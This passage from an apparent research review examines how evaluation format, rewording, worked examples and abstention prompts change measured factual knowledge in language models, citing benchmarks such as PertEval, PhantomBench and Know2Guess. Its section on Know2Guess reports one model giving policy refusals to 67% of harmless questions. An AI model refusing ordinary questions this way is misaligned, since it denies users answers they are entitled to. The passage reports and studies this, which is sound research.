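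*PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier and more drastic attempt to remove such habits. It reworded MMLU questions, reversed the options, relabelled them from A–D to U–X, placed them before the question, and asked models to judge every option instead of choosing one. It counted a question as mastered only if a model answered both the original and the most heavily altered version correctly. By this measure, GPT-4's ordinary score was 25.8 points too high.

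Requiring two successes removes most blind guesses. In the running example, a model would guess correctly both times on only a sixteenth of the facts it can't recall, so its score would fall from 55% to about 44%. But if it could still rule out the same two wrong options each time, it would score 55%, which is 15 points too high. The rule also counts resampling noise as missing knowledge. The 25.8 points are therefore not a clean estimate of false knowledge.

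Li and colleagues traced the fall mainly to models selecting extra wrong options, and suggested that the models had memorised the correct options in the original test. But choosing the best of four statements is also easier than judging each one separately. A model could rank the right answer above every alternative and still mark one of the alternatives as true.

### When the test misses knowledge

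Options can also hurt a model that knows the answer. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, asked models about long recordings in both formats. On one question that required a summary, all five models in the comparison answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when given a list of options.

Tempting wrong options also make the correction for guessing inaccurate. Suppose the model that recalls 40% of the facts picks a tempting wrong option whenever it doesn't know the answer. It never guesses correctly, so its score is 40%, which matches what it recalls. The correction would still subtract points for lucky guesses, lowering the estimate to 20%. The estimate for the same model could therefore be 20% or 60%, depending on the wrong options.

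In free-form tests, by contrast, a grader may reject an unexpected correct answer, as happened in Aijaz and colleagues' pilot. It can also reject an answer for being too long. *Knowing but Not Saying* analysed 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before further training on medical questions but incorrectly afterwards, under exact-match grading. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too wordy or in the wrong form. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

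Much of the drop in the model's TriviaQA score after that training therefore came from how it wrote its answers, not from lost recall. In one example, the model gave the right answer and then added an unnecessary explanation.

Using a language model as the grader removes the need for an exact match, but the score then depends on which model does the grading. Piercy and colleagues had two models grade the same free-form answers, and the accuracies differed by up to 11.9 points. Multiple-choice grading can also be too strict. On one video test, the official grading program accepted only a bare letter and scored a model at 17.3%. Most of the model's answers were letters in brackets, and a more flexible program scored the same answers at 50.8%.

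### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose a way to keep free-form questions while making the grading more reliable. The model under test receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Because the reference supplies the fact, this task is easier than grading an answer without one.

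To compare ways of grading, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the running example with two options ruled out, multiple choice and free-form testing agree on 70% of the facts: 40% right in both and 30% wrong in both. The average share of right answers is 55%, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and

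π = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

The researchers first used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check. The multiple-choice results agreed with the program's grading at π = 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements, the model got the problem right only when given options. A 671-billion-parameter model that judged the free-form answers without a reference answer reached π = 0.72, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model that compared them with the reference reached 0.97.

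Most knowledge questions have no such program, so people graded 800 free-form responses that four leading models gave to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best models at matching responses to reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades much less. The comparison favours matching somewhat, because the human graders also compared each response with the reference answer.

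Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of models. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in rank, while several of OpenAI's smaller models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points across the models. A fixed correction for guessing would lower the scores without changing their order, so it can't explain the changes in ranking. The models must differ in how much they gain from seeing the options or in how well they write answers that match the reference.

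These changes fit the relative view, on which neither ranking is wrong. But someone who thinks each model has its own boundary could reply that some models are better at eliminating options, which introduces error into the multiple-choice ranking. Chandak and colleagues avoid the dispute by stating that they want to measure how well a model generates answers. Poor agreement with that standard doesn't show that multiple choice measures stored knowledge poorly, because some of its apparent false positives may be facts that the model recognises but can't produce.

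Answer matching also requires questions that make sense without their options and have only one right answer. More than half of the original questions did not meet this requirement, and the rest were more often about science and mathematics. A free-form score from a converted test is therefore not comparable with the published multiple-choice score for the whole test.

### Revealing the options late

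Piercy and colleagues studied when the options help agents, which here are systems that search a video in steps before answering. Each agent first worked through a question without options while the researchers saved its state at every step. They then returned the agent to the halfway point or the last step, showed it the options and had it continue or choose. For comparison, they also gave the finished free-form answer to another model that had not seen the video. That model picked the option closest in meaning or declined to pick one.

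The table gives accuracy, in percent, for one agent on three of the tests. The last column shows the free-form scores from the two graders.

| Test | Options from the start | Options at halfway | Options at the last step | Free-form answer matched to an option | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 55.5 and 55.2 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 18.2 and 24.2 |
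| LVBench | 82.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 67.8 | 58.7 and 53.3 |

In all 18 combinations of agent and test, agents that saw the options only at the last step scored within 3.4 points of agents that saw them from the start. The options therefore mostly helped the agents choose an answer at the end and did little to help them find evidence. On EgoSchema, much of the gap between the formats came from grading. Matching the same free-form answers to options raised the score from about 20% to 73%.

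Late disclosure, in which the agent saw the options only after searching, beat matching the agent's written answer to an option in 17 of the 18 combinations, even though both began with the same search. When the agent saw the options, it could use evidence it had left out of its written answer, and it could also eliminate options or guess. Without any video, this agent still scored 44% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, and revealing the options late does not remove that advantage.

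Raman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text questions. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-form performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, but not when they could also reason about the options. A test of stored facts could use the same order, recording the model's free-form answer before showing it the options.

### Comparing the formats item by item

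Huang and colleagues compared five models' multiple-choice and free-form answers to the same audio questions and counted the items that models got right in only one format. They treated a free-form answer as right if it earned at least 80% of the available marks and as wrong if it earned at most 20%. The table excludes the roughly 39% of pairs whose free-form score fell between these limits.

| | Free-form right | Free-form wrong |
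|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice right** | 21% | 19% |
| **Multiple choice wrong** | 6% | 15% |

Nearly half of the questions in the table that were answered correctly in multiple choice were answered wrongly in free form. Of the 27 points for correct free-form answers, 6 came from questions answered wrongly in multiple choice. Treating the free-form test as a harder version of multiple choice would miss those 6 points.

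Guessing probably explains much of the 19%. The free-form answer was wrong in 34% of all pairs, and blind guessing would turn a quarter of these, or 8.5 points, into right choices. A text-only model given the question and options but no audio scored 41%. If the audio models did equally well without using the audio, they would gain about 14 points, leaving only 5 for recognition. This is a rough estimate, since the questions they failed may also have been harder to guess.

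Models may recognize an answer that they don't produce on their own. When asked when a customer first began to speak, all five models chose the correct time, 08:12, from a list of four. None gave that time without the list, although two quoted the customer's opening words. Across the questions about when something happened, free-form scores were about half the multiple-choice scores.

The audio and video studies test perception more than stored facts, because the answer is in the recording. A model can compare each time listed as an option with the recording at that point. In a closed-book test, it can compare the options only with what its parameters contain.

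### Recognising a fact the model can't produce

Recognition gives another explanation for the score of 70% in the running example. Suppose the model recalls 40% of the facts, recognises another 20% when it sees the answer, and guesses blindly on the remaining 40%. It then scores

0.40 + 0.20 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.70

The usual correction now correctly gives 60% as the share of facts that the model can either recall or recognise. For a model that reached 70% by ruling out two options, 60% would be 20 points too high. Better wrong options would distinguish the two models. If every option were equally plausible to someone who lacked the fact, the model that relied on elimination would score 55%, while the one that recognised answers would still score 70%.

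*Knowing but Not Saying* also tested the same TriviaQA facts in both formats. After the medical training, the share of exact free-form answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The model still ranked the first word or word-piece of the right answer about as highly as before, so the facts were evidently still in its parameters. But most of the failures were in the length or form of the answer, and a few examples in the prompt recovered most of the answers. The experiment therefore contains fewer cases where the model could recognize a fact but not recall it than the scores suggest.

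In WikiProfile, models answering reverse questions recognised answers that they could not produce. This result comes closer to supporting the argument, although some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. If such results hold up with harder options, they favour the view that models store facts they can retrieve only when asked certain questions. A model that reliably chooses the right answer from options that are equally plausible without the fact must have something in its parameters that links the question to that answer.

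A model may have that link without having stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. It could choose the Boardwalk because the name often appears near "Oasis" in its training text. Adding Knebworth, where Oasis played two famous concerts in 1996, to the list of options would test this. A model with only a loose association between the band and its venues would often choose Knebworth, while one that had stored the fact would not.

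## Rewording the question and adding worked examples

A free-form question keeps the right answer out of the prompt, but the researcher still has to choose its wording and whether to put solved examples before it. Both choices can change which facts a model gets right, and a better score does not always mean the model has recalled more.

### What a new wording can change

A researcher could reword the question "At which club did Oasis play its first gig?" in several ways, but most of them change more than the words.

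| New question | What changes |
|---|---|
| Which club hosted the first Oasis gig? | Only the wording |
| At which Manchester club did Oasis play its first gig? | It adds a cue |
| Where did Oasis play its first gig? | It allows more answers, such as "Manchester" |
| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | It reverses the relation |
| In what year did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk? | It takes the gig at the Boardwalk for granted and asks for another fact |

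Only the question about which club hosted the gig tests the effect of wording alone. Cues in a prompt's wording can be hard to spot. In earlier work on which positions people have held, the prompt "x is elected y" did better than "x has the position of y". Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that "elected" rules out posts such as professor and favours posts such as president. A model could therefore do better with that prompt without recalling anything more about the person.

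### Equal scores on different facts

Even when a rewording keeps the meaning, a total score can hide its effect. Suppose that wording A and wording B each get 60 out of 100 facts right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 40 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a model is tested on 100 facts with two wordings, and it gets 60 right with each wording but only 40 right with both. The scores are equal, but the results differ on 40 facts. In general, if the model gets s facts right with each wording and b right with both, the results differ on 2(s − b) facts. With two scores of 60, they could differ on as few as 0 facts or as many as 80. In this example, the knowledge boundary encloses 80 facts if one success is enough and 40 if the model must succeed with both wordings.

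*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of hand-written rewordings of questions, to measure how often a model's answer changes with the wording. The models of the time often gave inconsistent answers.

PromptSET, a larger collection, has nine rewordings for each of 11,469 questions. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, took the questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions often combine several facts, and had two small open models reword and answer them. Some of their examples show how easily a rewording can change the question. Llama 3.1 correctly answered "Khartoum" when asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, but failed when "city" became "geographical location", a phrase that also fits "Sudan". When asked in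 a reworded question for the name of the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, the model answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which describes Wayne Knight correctly but doesn't name him. Neither failure is good evidence that the model had lost access to the fact.

Razavi and colleagues tested whether a program could predict which prompts would succeed. Llama 3.1 did this poorly. On the TriviaQA questions, it predicted success for almost every prompt that succeeded, but fewer than half of its predictions of success were correct. A trained text classifier was right about 66% of the time, but it may have been recognising hard questions rather than distinguishing good wordings from bad ones. A better test would have it pick the more successful of two wordings of the same question.

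### Flips between right, wrong and no answer

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their rewordings more strictly. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining rewording asked for the same information as its original, and another model checked that each question in the pair implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases.

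Thirteen models answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted. They then compared the grade on the original question with the most common grade across all its wordings. The table shows some of the results on SimpleQA, in percent.

| Model | Right, original wording | Right, most common verdict | Original and most common verdicts differ | At least two wordings disagree |
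|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

GPT-4.1's score changed by only a tenth of a point, although the verdict changed on 14% of the questions. Qwen3-1.7B got the same score both ways on TruthfulQA, but 23% of its verdicts differed.

These figures exaggerate how much the knowledge boundary moved, because they include changes between a wrong answer and no attempt. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B was right on about 1% of questions under either measure, so fewer than 2% can have changed to or from a right answer. The other 20% or so must have changed between wrong and not attempted. By the same reasoning, at least 7 of Qwen3-32B's 15 points are changes of this kind. GPT-4.1's totals don't show how many of its changes were.

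Greedy decoding also makes small changes look large. If a rewording lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the verdict can flip just as it would if the probability fell from 99% to 1%. Sampling several answers to each wording would distinguish the two cases. Calderon and colleagues sampled repeatedly, but their tests of phrasing compared totals, so their null result doesn't conflict with these flips.

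Larger Qwen3 models answered more consistently, as did models that reasoned first. *RoParQ* (2025) also reports that consistency typically rises with size but that gaps remain. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording the ARC science questions lowered the scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some answers changed from wrong to right. The newest models in Faghih and colleagues' study date from 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

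For some models, the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording was about 30 points higher than the share answered correctly as originally worded. Faghih and colleagues regard this gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. To recover some of it, they had models write their own rewordings before answering. Six of the seven models then gave more right answers on a subset of SimpleQA, but their other responses changed too:

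| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. The change was mostly that it attempted more questions, and some of the extra answers were right. GPT-4.1 is better evidence of improved recall because its wrong answers hardly increased, but its right answers rose by only 2.4 points.

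### Questions about things that don't exist

A question can also contain an assumption. "When did the Battle for Wagner take place?" implies that there was such a battle. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how models respond to such assumptions by asking about 62,411 invented concepts. Any date a model gives for one of these concepts is made up.

Jung and Gonen invented technical terms by mixing parts of real ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then swapped it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names of events, places and creative works by joining a common pattern such as "Methods in" to words from another name. They generated 109,573 candidates and discarded the 31,001 that appeared in a collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens of text. After they removed names with overused patterns,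 36,901 terms and 25,510 names remained. A web search later flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but excluding these hardly changed the results.

The questions asked whether each concept existed, what it meant, or what date or place was associated with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained. Jung and Gonen use "abstain" broadly to include expressing doubt, asking for context, and suggesting that the user meant something else. They also count the reply "No, that isn't a real term", which is the right answer to a question about whether the concept exists.

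Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. On average, they failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence, 22.0% of those about dates, 28.7% of those about places and 33.4% of those about meaning. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 46% of the existence questions and 87% of the meaning questions. Without it, the averages for those two kinds fall to about 10% and 23%.

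The assumption that something exists can't be the only cause of made-up answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date in only 1.4% of cases, but accepted 10.0% of the concepts when asked whether they existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning can have many plausible answers, while a date or place has to be more specific. Some of the invented terms also have a fairly clear meaning. Someone who has never heard of "levamisole dermatitis" could work out that it would be a skin inflammation linked to the drug levamisole. A model that explained this without expressing doubt would count as hallucinating.

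Jung and Gonen tested newer and proprietary models on 1,060 of the terms and 1,200 of the names. Each cell gives the percentage of responses that did not abstain, first for terms and then for names. They ran GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 / 10.4 | 33.2 / 31.7 | 12.5 / 37.8 | 16.4 / 40.3 |
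| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 / 14.2 | 40.5 / 38.0 | 22.3 / 25.7 | 30.7 / 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 / 8.7 | 37.0 / 18.9 | 7.0 / 10.8 | 19.2 / 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 / 9.0 | 41.6 / 30.8 | 14.1 / 14.3 | 27.1 / 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 / 4.7 | 54.8 / 61.5 | 55.0 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 80.4 |

Newer models did not consistently do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher rate than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap between the two questions was widest for GPT-OSS, which accepted 4% of the invented terms as real but gave a place for 73% of them. So for at least two thirds of the terms, it must have abstained when asked whether the term was real but given a place when asked for one.

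### Whether it is still the same question

"Was there a Battle for Wagner?" and "When was the Battle for Wagner?" would have different answers even if the battle were real, so they are not paraphrases. Under Yin and colleagues' definition of the knowledge boundary, they would be questions about two different facts, so PhantomBench doesn't show a model knowing a fact under one wording and not another. Its results suggest that a model can have enough information to doubt that something exists, but fail to use that information when the question assumes the thing exists.

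Another pair of questions would isolate the assumption better:

- When did the Battle for Wagner take place?
- Did the Battle for Wagner take place and, if so, when?

Both wordings ask for the date, but only one assumes there was a battle. A researcher should also try the pair on real but obscure battles, because the added doubt could stop a model from giving dates it would otherwise get right. PhantomBench alone can't detect this, since a model that denied everything would get a perfect score. The three models that abstained most on the invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B) also tended to abstain more often on common real ones.

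The results are still relevant to real facts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts, compared with 0.31 for common ones. PhantomBench is therefore a reasonable guide to how a model behaves when asked about something obscure, but it can't measure how many obscure facts the model has stored, because the invented concepts have no facts to store. Someone who asks when an event happened usually believes that it did, so questions that assume this are closer to ordinary use.

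### What worked examples can teach

Worked examples can change a score more than most rewordings do. Yin and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2 could complete "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is" after four similar statements, such as "The mother tongue of Michel Denisot is French." With one wording per fact, such examples raised the share of ParaRel facts that LLaMA2 got right from 34.43% to 58.23%. LLaMA2 scored slightly lower than this when they tried every ready-made wording without examples, and higher with searched prompts. On KAssess, examples raised LLaMA2's score by only about 8 points, and GPT-2's fell slightly.

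Examples can teach a model the form of the answer. When Wu and colleagues gave a small LLaMA2 model the words "Peter Grünberg was born in", it continued with "Munich in 1939". After two examples that gave other scientists' birth years, it continued directly with 1939. It did so even when the years in the examples were wrong or the people were invented, so the examples worked by showing that the answer should be a year, not by supplying useful facts.

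Worked examples can also show a model what kind of answer is expected. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) examined this in BERT-era models. For questions about country of citizenship, examples raised one model's accuracy by 43 percentage points and its share of answers of the right kind by 84 percentage points. Every answer that changed from wrong to right also changed in kind. For questions about native language, examples barely changed the kind of answer the model gave, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

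Models also copy incidental patterns in the worked examples. *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) used questions with several right answers and listed the answers in the examples alphabetically. LLaMA2's answers then followed that order about 94% of the time, compared with 51–59% when the order in the examples was random. The alphabetical lists also led it to give 1.5 more answers per question on average. Longer lists can contain more right answers even if the model's recall is no better.

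Yin and colleagues' control with false statements puts a rough limit on how far examples lead a model to produce whatever answer the researcher is looking for. Examples raised the share of false target answers that LLaMA2 produced from 1.32% to 4.56%, compared with a gain of 24 points on true facts. But the examples in this control were also false, such as one giving IBM as the creator of Windows Embedded CE 6.0, a Microsoft product. The model may have picked up a pattern of naming the wrong company, so the control doesn't separate copying from guessing. As with searched prompts, it also provides little evidence about guesses at plausible answers.

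### Asking with examples alone

Wu and colleagues remove the question from the prompt. To test a model's knowledge of Einstein's birth year, they give it other scientists' names and birth years, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and check whether it continues with 1879. The examples therefore have to convey both the question and the form of the answer.

A single example pair of a name and a birth year is too few. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", the small LLaMA2 model wrote 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four correct pairs, it wrote his birth year, 1939. When three of the four pairs had wrong birth years, it wrote 2007 again. Wu and colleagues used 50 pairs because accuracy was fairly stable by that point in the models they tried. Models with higher accuracy needed fewer pairs.

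They compared this method with worded prompts on 12 kinds of fact and four open models, using two tests. In the open-ended test, the right answer had to appear in what the model wrote. In the other, they computed the probability that the model assigned to the right answer and to 99 wrong ones, without listing these options in the prompt, and checked whether the right answer scored highest. The wrong answers came from other facts of the same kind, so a birth year was compared only with other birth years.

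| How the researchers asked | Open-ended | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 45% | 71% |
| Prompts mined automatically | 32% | 50% |
| 50 examples, no question | 61% | 78% |

Compared with the prompts written by people, the worked examples raised the score by 16 points in the open-ended test but by only 7 when the model had to rank 100 answers of the right kind. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have come from getting the form and kind of answer right. The gap between the examples and the mined prompts barely shrank, from 29 points to 28. Those prompts may have conveyed the question so poorly that limiting the answers to the right kind didn't help.

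Wording mattered much less once there were 50 examples. For facts about which channel first broadcast a programme, Wu and colleagues compared examples that had a phrase between the programme's name and the channel with examples that had only a space. The models did about as well with the space, and some did better.

This method may not measure the same knowledge as a question does. If a model completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with Berlin, it has matched Germany and Berlin to the other pairs. As Wu and colleagues note, that doesn't show that it knows this relation is called "capital". Answering "What is the capital of Germany?" correctly requires the model to connect the word to the relation, but not to infer the relation from a list. On the relative view, the two methods therefore measure different boundaries. Someone who thinks that the model has a boundary of its own could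 count success by either method as enough to show that the model knows the fact.

### Better access, better formatting or a better guess

When examples raise a score, the model may have recalled more facts, formatted answers it already had in a way the grader accepts, or guessed better. Formatting alone can have a large effect. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, four examples recovered most of the answers a model had seemed to lose.

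Wu and colleagues' ranking test removes most of the effect of formatting and of answers of the wrong kind, but the model can still guess among answers of the right kind. If most of the examples give French as a person's native language, the model could rank French first for everyone, including people it has never encountered.

To measure such guessing, a researcher could use the same prompts to ask about people who became known only after the model's training ended, choosing them so that their answers have the same mix of languages. Suppose that a plain question gets 40% of the original facts right and a prompt with examples gets 60%. Regrading the plain answers by meaning raises their score to 47%, so formatting explains 7 of the 20 points. On the new people, the plain question succeeds 5% of the time and the prompt with examples 15%. Using these rates in the correction for guessing gives

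plain: (0.47 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.44

with examples: (0.60 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.53

About 9 of the 20 points remain as evidence of better access. This estimate is still too high if the model guesses better about people it has at least heard of.

### Examples the model knows and examples it doesn't

Lee and colleagues asked whether it matters if the model knows the facts in its examples. They tested LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5 with sets of five examples that the model could answer fully, about halfway, or not at all. Their score combined the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of accepted answers it found.

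Half-known examples gave both models their best exact-match scores on all three tests of multi-answer questions, but never by more than 0.4 points over the next best set, which was sometimes a random selection of examples. On one test, LLaMA2 scored 17.2 with unknown examples, 18.5 with half-known ones and 18.3 with known ones. On another, unknown examples did better than known ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that half-known examples prompt a model both to use what it knows and to make educated guesses, in which case part of their small advantage would come from guessing.

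Wrong examples seem to do more harm than unfamiliar ones, at least when the examples have to convey the question. Wu and colleagues used a list of 200 laureates and their birth years. When they replaced 40 entries with invented people, the probability that Mistral-7B assigned to the correct years of nearby entries hardly changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong years, that probability fell sharply. Checking that the examples are correct is therefore probably more important for a test of the knowledge boundary than choosing ones the model already knows.

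### Examples that say "I don't know"

If every example gives an answer, a model may learn that it should always answer, so some examples could show abstention instead. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varies the share of examples whose answer is "UNANSWERED", but it also varies how strongly the instruction encourages refusal. Any difference in results between its prompts could come from either change.

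In other studies, the effect of worked examples on abstention varied widely. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions, each with several worked examples chosen for their similarity to it. The examples made a negligible difference to how often the models abstained. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests with a single example, the share of questions flagged as unknown ranged from about 8% to 73%, depending on the example. Choosing several new examples for every question, as Machcha and colleagues did, may average out the effect of any single example.

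To isolate the effect of the share of abstaining examples, a researcher could keep the instruction and eight example questions the same and change only how many of the eight have "I don't know" as their answer. One version would give that answer to questions the model gets wrong, and another would give it to questions picked at random. Comparing the two would help show whether the model learns when to abstain or only how often.

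Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right when all the examples in the prompt have answers, and that adding examples that abstain makes it abstain on 40. If it only copies the rate of abstention in the examples, it will abstain on right and wrong answers alike, leaving 30 right and 30 wrong. If it learns to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, it might leave 46 right and 14 wrong. A test that counted only right answers would show a loss of 20 facts in the first case and 4 in the second, although the model's parameters are the same in both.

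## Instructions about when to say "I don't know"

A prompt can indicate when a model should abstain, through either worked examples or a direct instruction. Both methods can change the model's *coverage* (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those questions without changing its parameters. In the example of 100 questions, abstaining on 40 lowered coverage to 60%. Accuracy on the remaining 60 stayed at 50% when the model abstained at random and rose to 77% when it abstained selectively.

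### The same questions with four prompts

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes with 1,200 questions. Of these, 960 come from public question sets and have known answers. The other 240 ask about invented people, works and records, such as the winner of a made-up medal, so the right response is to abstain. The paper evaluated nine open models with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters on the test portion, which has 867 answerable questions and 213 about invented subjects.

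All nine models received a standard prompt, and three of them also received the other prompts listed here. The first three prompts ask for the same four lines: a decision (answer, abstain or refuse on policy grounds), a confidence from 0 to 100, the answer and a reason code.

- The standard prompt describes the model as careful and permits abstention only when the answer is unknown or cannot be determined.
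- The compact prompt begins with an instruction to answer or explicitly abstain. It defines abstention in the same way but leaves out the word "only".
- The delimiter-heavy prompt puts markers around the question and the reply, and keeps the word "only".
- The answer-only prompt asks for a short answer and a best guess if the model is uncertain.

The table gives the results for two of the models, in percent.

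| Model | Prompt | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on invented questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Answer-only | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 41.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Compact | 37.5 | 6.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Delimiter-heavy | 44.2 | 1.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answer-only | 32.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 27.7 | 32.9 | 80.8 |
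| Qwen2.5-3B | Compact | 36.2 | 12.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Delimiter-heavy | 21.6 | 36.2 | 69.0 |

With the compact prompt instead of the standard one, Llama-3-8B abstained on 131 more invented questions and 51 more answerable ones, and gave 34 fewer right answers. If those 51 questions had been a random sample, it would have lost only about 21 right answers. Either it tended to abstain on questions it would have got right, or the new prompt also changed some of its answers. The second explanation is plausible because Llama's accuracy differed by 9 points between the answer-only and delimiter-heavy prompts, even though it rarely or never abstained on answerable questions with either. Part of that difference may come from how the model wrote its answers, since the grading required exact matches.

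Meng and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-3B as comparatively stable between the standard and compact prompts. Their main score, the share of all questions on which a model either answers correctly or rightly abstains, went from 38.2% to 38.4% for Qwen. But the model gave 74 more right answers and abstained on 71 fewer invented questions, two large changes that nearly cancelled out in the score. The same change of prompt made Llama more cautious and Qwen less cautious, so a researcher can't assume that a wording will affect every model the same way. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) had already compared a milder and a stronger instruction to abstain, and found that the stronger one generally helped larger models, while smaller models often did better with the milder one.

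The third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a policy refusal to 67% of the questions with the standard prompt, including harmless ones. It got 8% of the answerable questions right with this prompt and 29% with the answer-only prompt. A researcher who used only the standard prompt would have missed most of the facts the model could supply.

The answer-only prompt doesn't allow abstention, so a model given this prompt gets no credit on invented questions. Even if it answered every answerable question correctly, it would score only 80%. The main score therefore puts this prompt at a disadvantage even if it draws out more knowledge, and accuracy on the answerable questions is the fairer comparison.

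### Invented questions and real gaps

A model may abstain on invented questions because of how they are written. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on patterns of words and letters, with no factual information. It separated invented from answerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" were signs of an invented question. They warn that abstention on these questions therefore isn't proof of self-knowledge.

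Their results for real questions support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-9B had the best main score and abstained on 92% of the invented questions. On the answerable ones, it gave 419 right answers and 399 wrong ones and abstained 49 times, so it abstained on only 11% of those it did not get right. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B abstained on 94% of the invented questions and 6% of the real ones it did not get right. Strict grading probably turned some right answers into wrong ones, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A model can be very good at abstaining on invented questions and still guess at most of the real facts it lacks.

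### An extra option to choose

A prompt can also permit abstention by including it as an answer option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that models sometimes abstain because the option is there. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite questions from two logic tests, in which a model must decide whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, although every conclusion was either true or false. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

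Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option's position also made little difference. On 66% of the questions where models had abstained, they abstained again in all three reruns.

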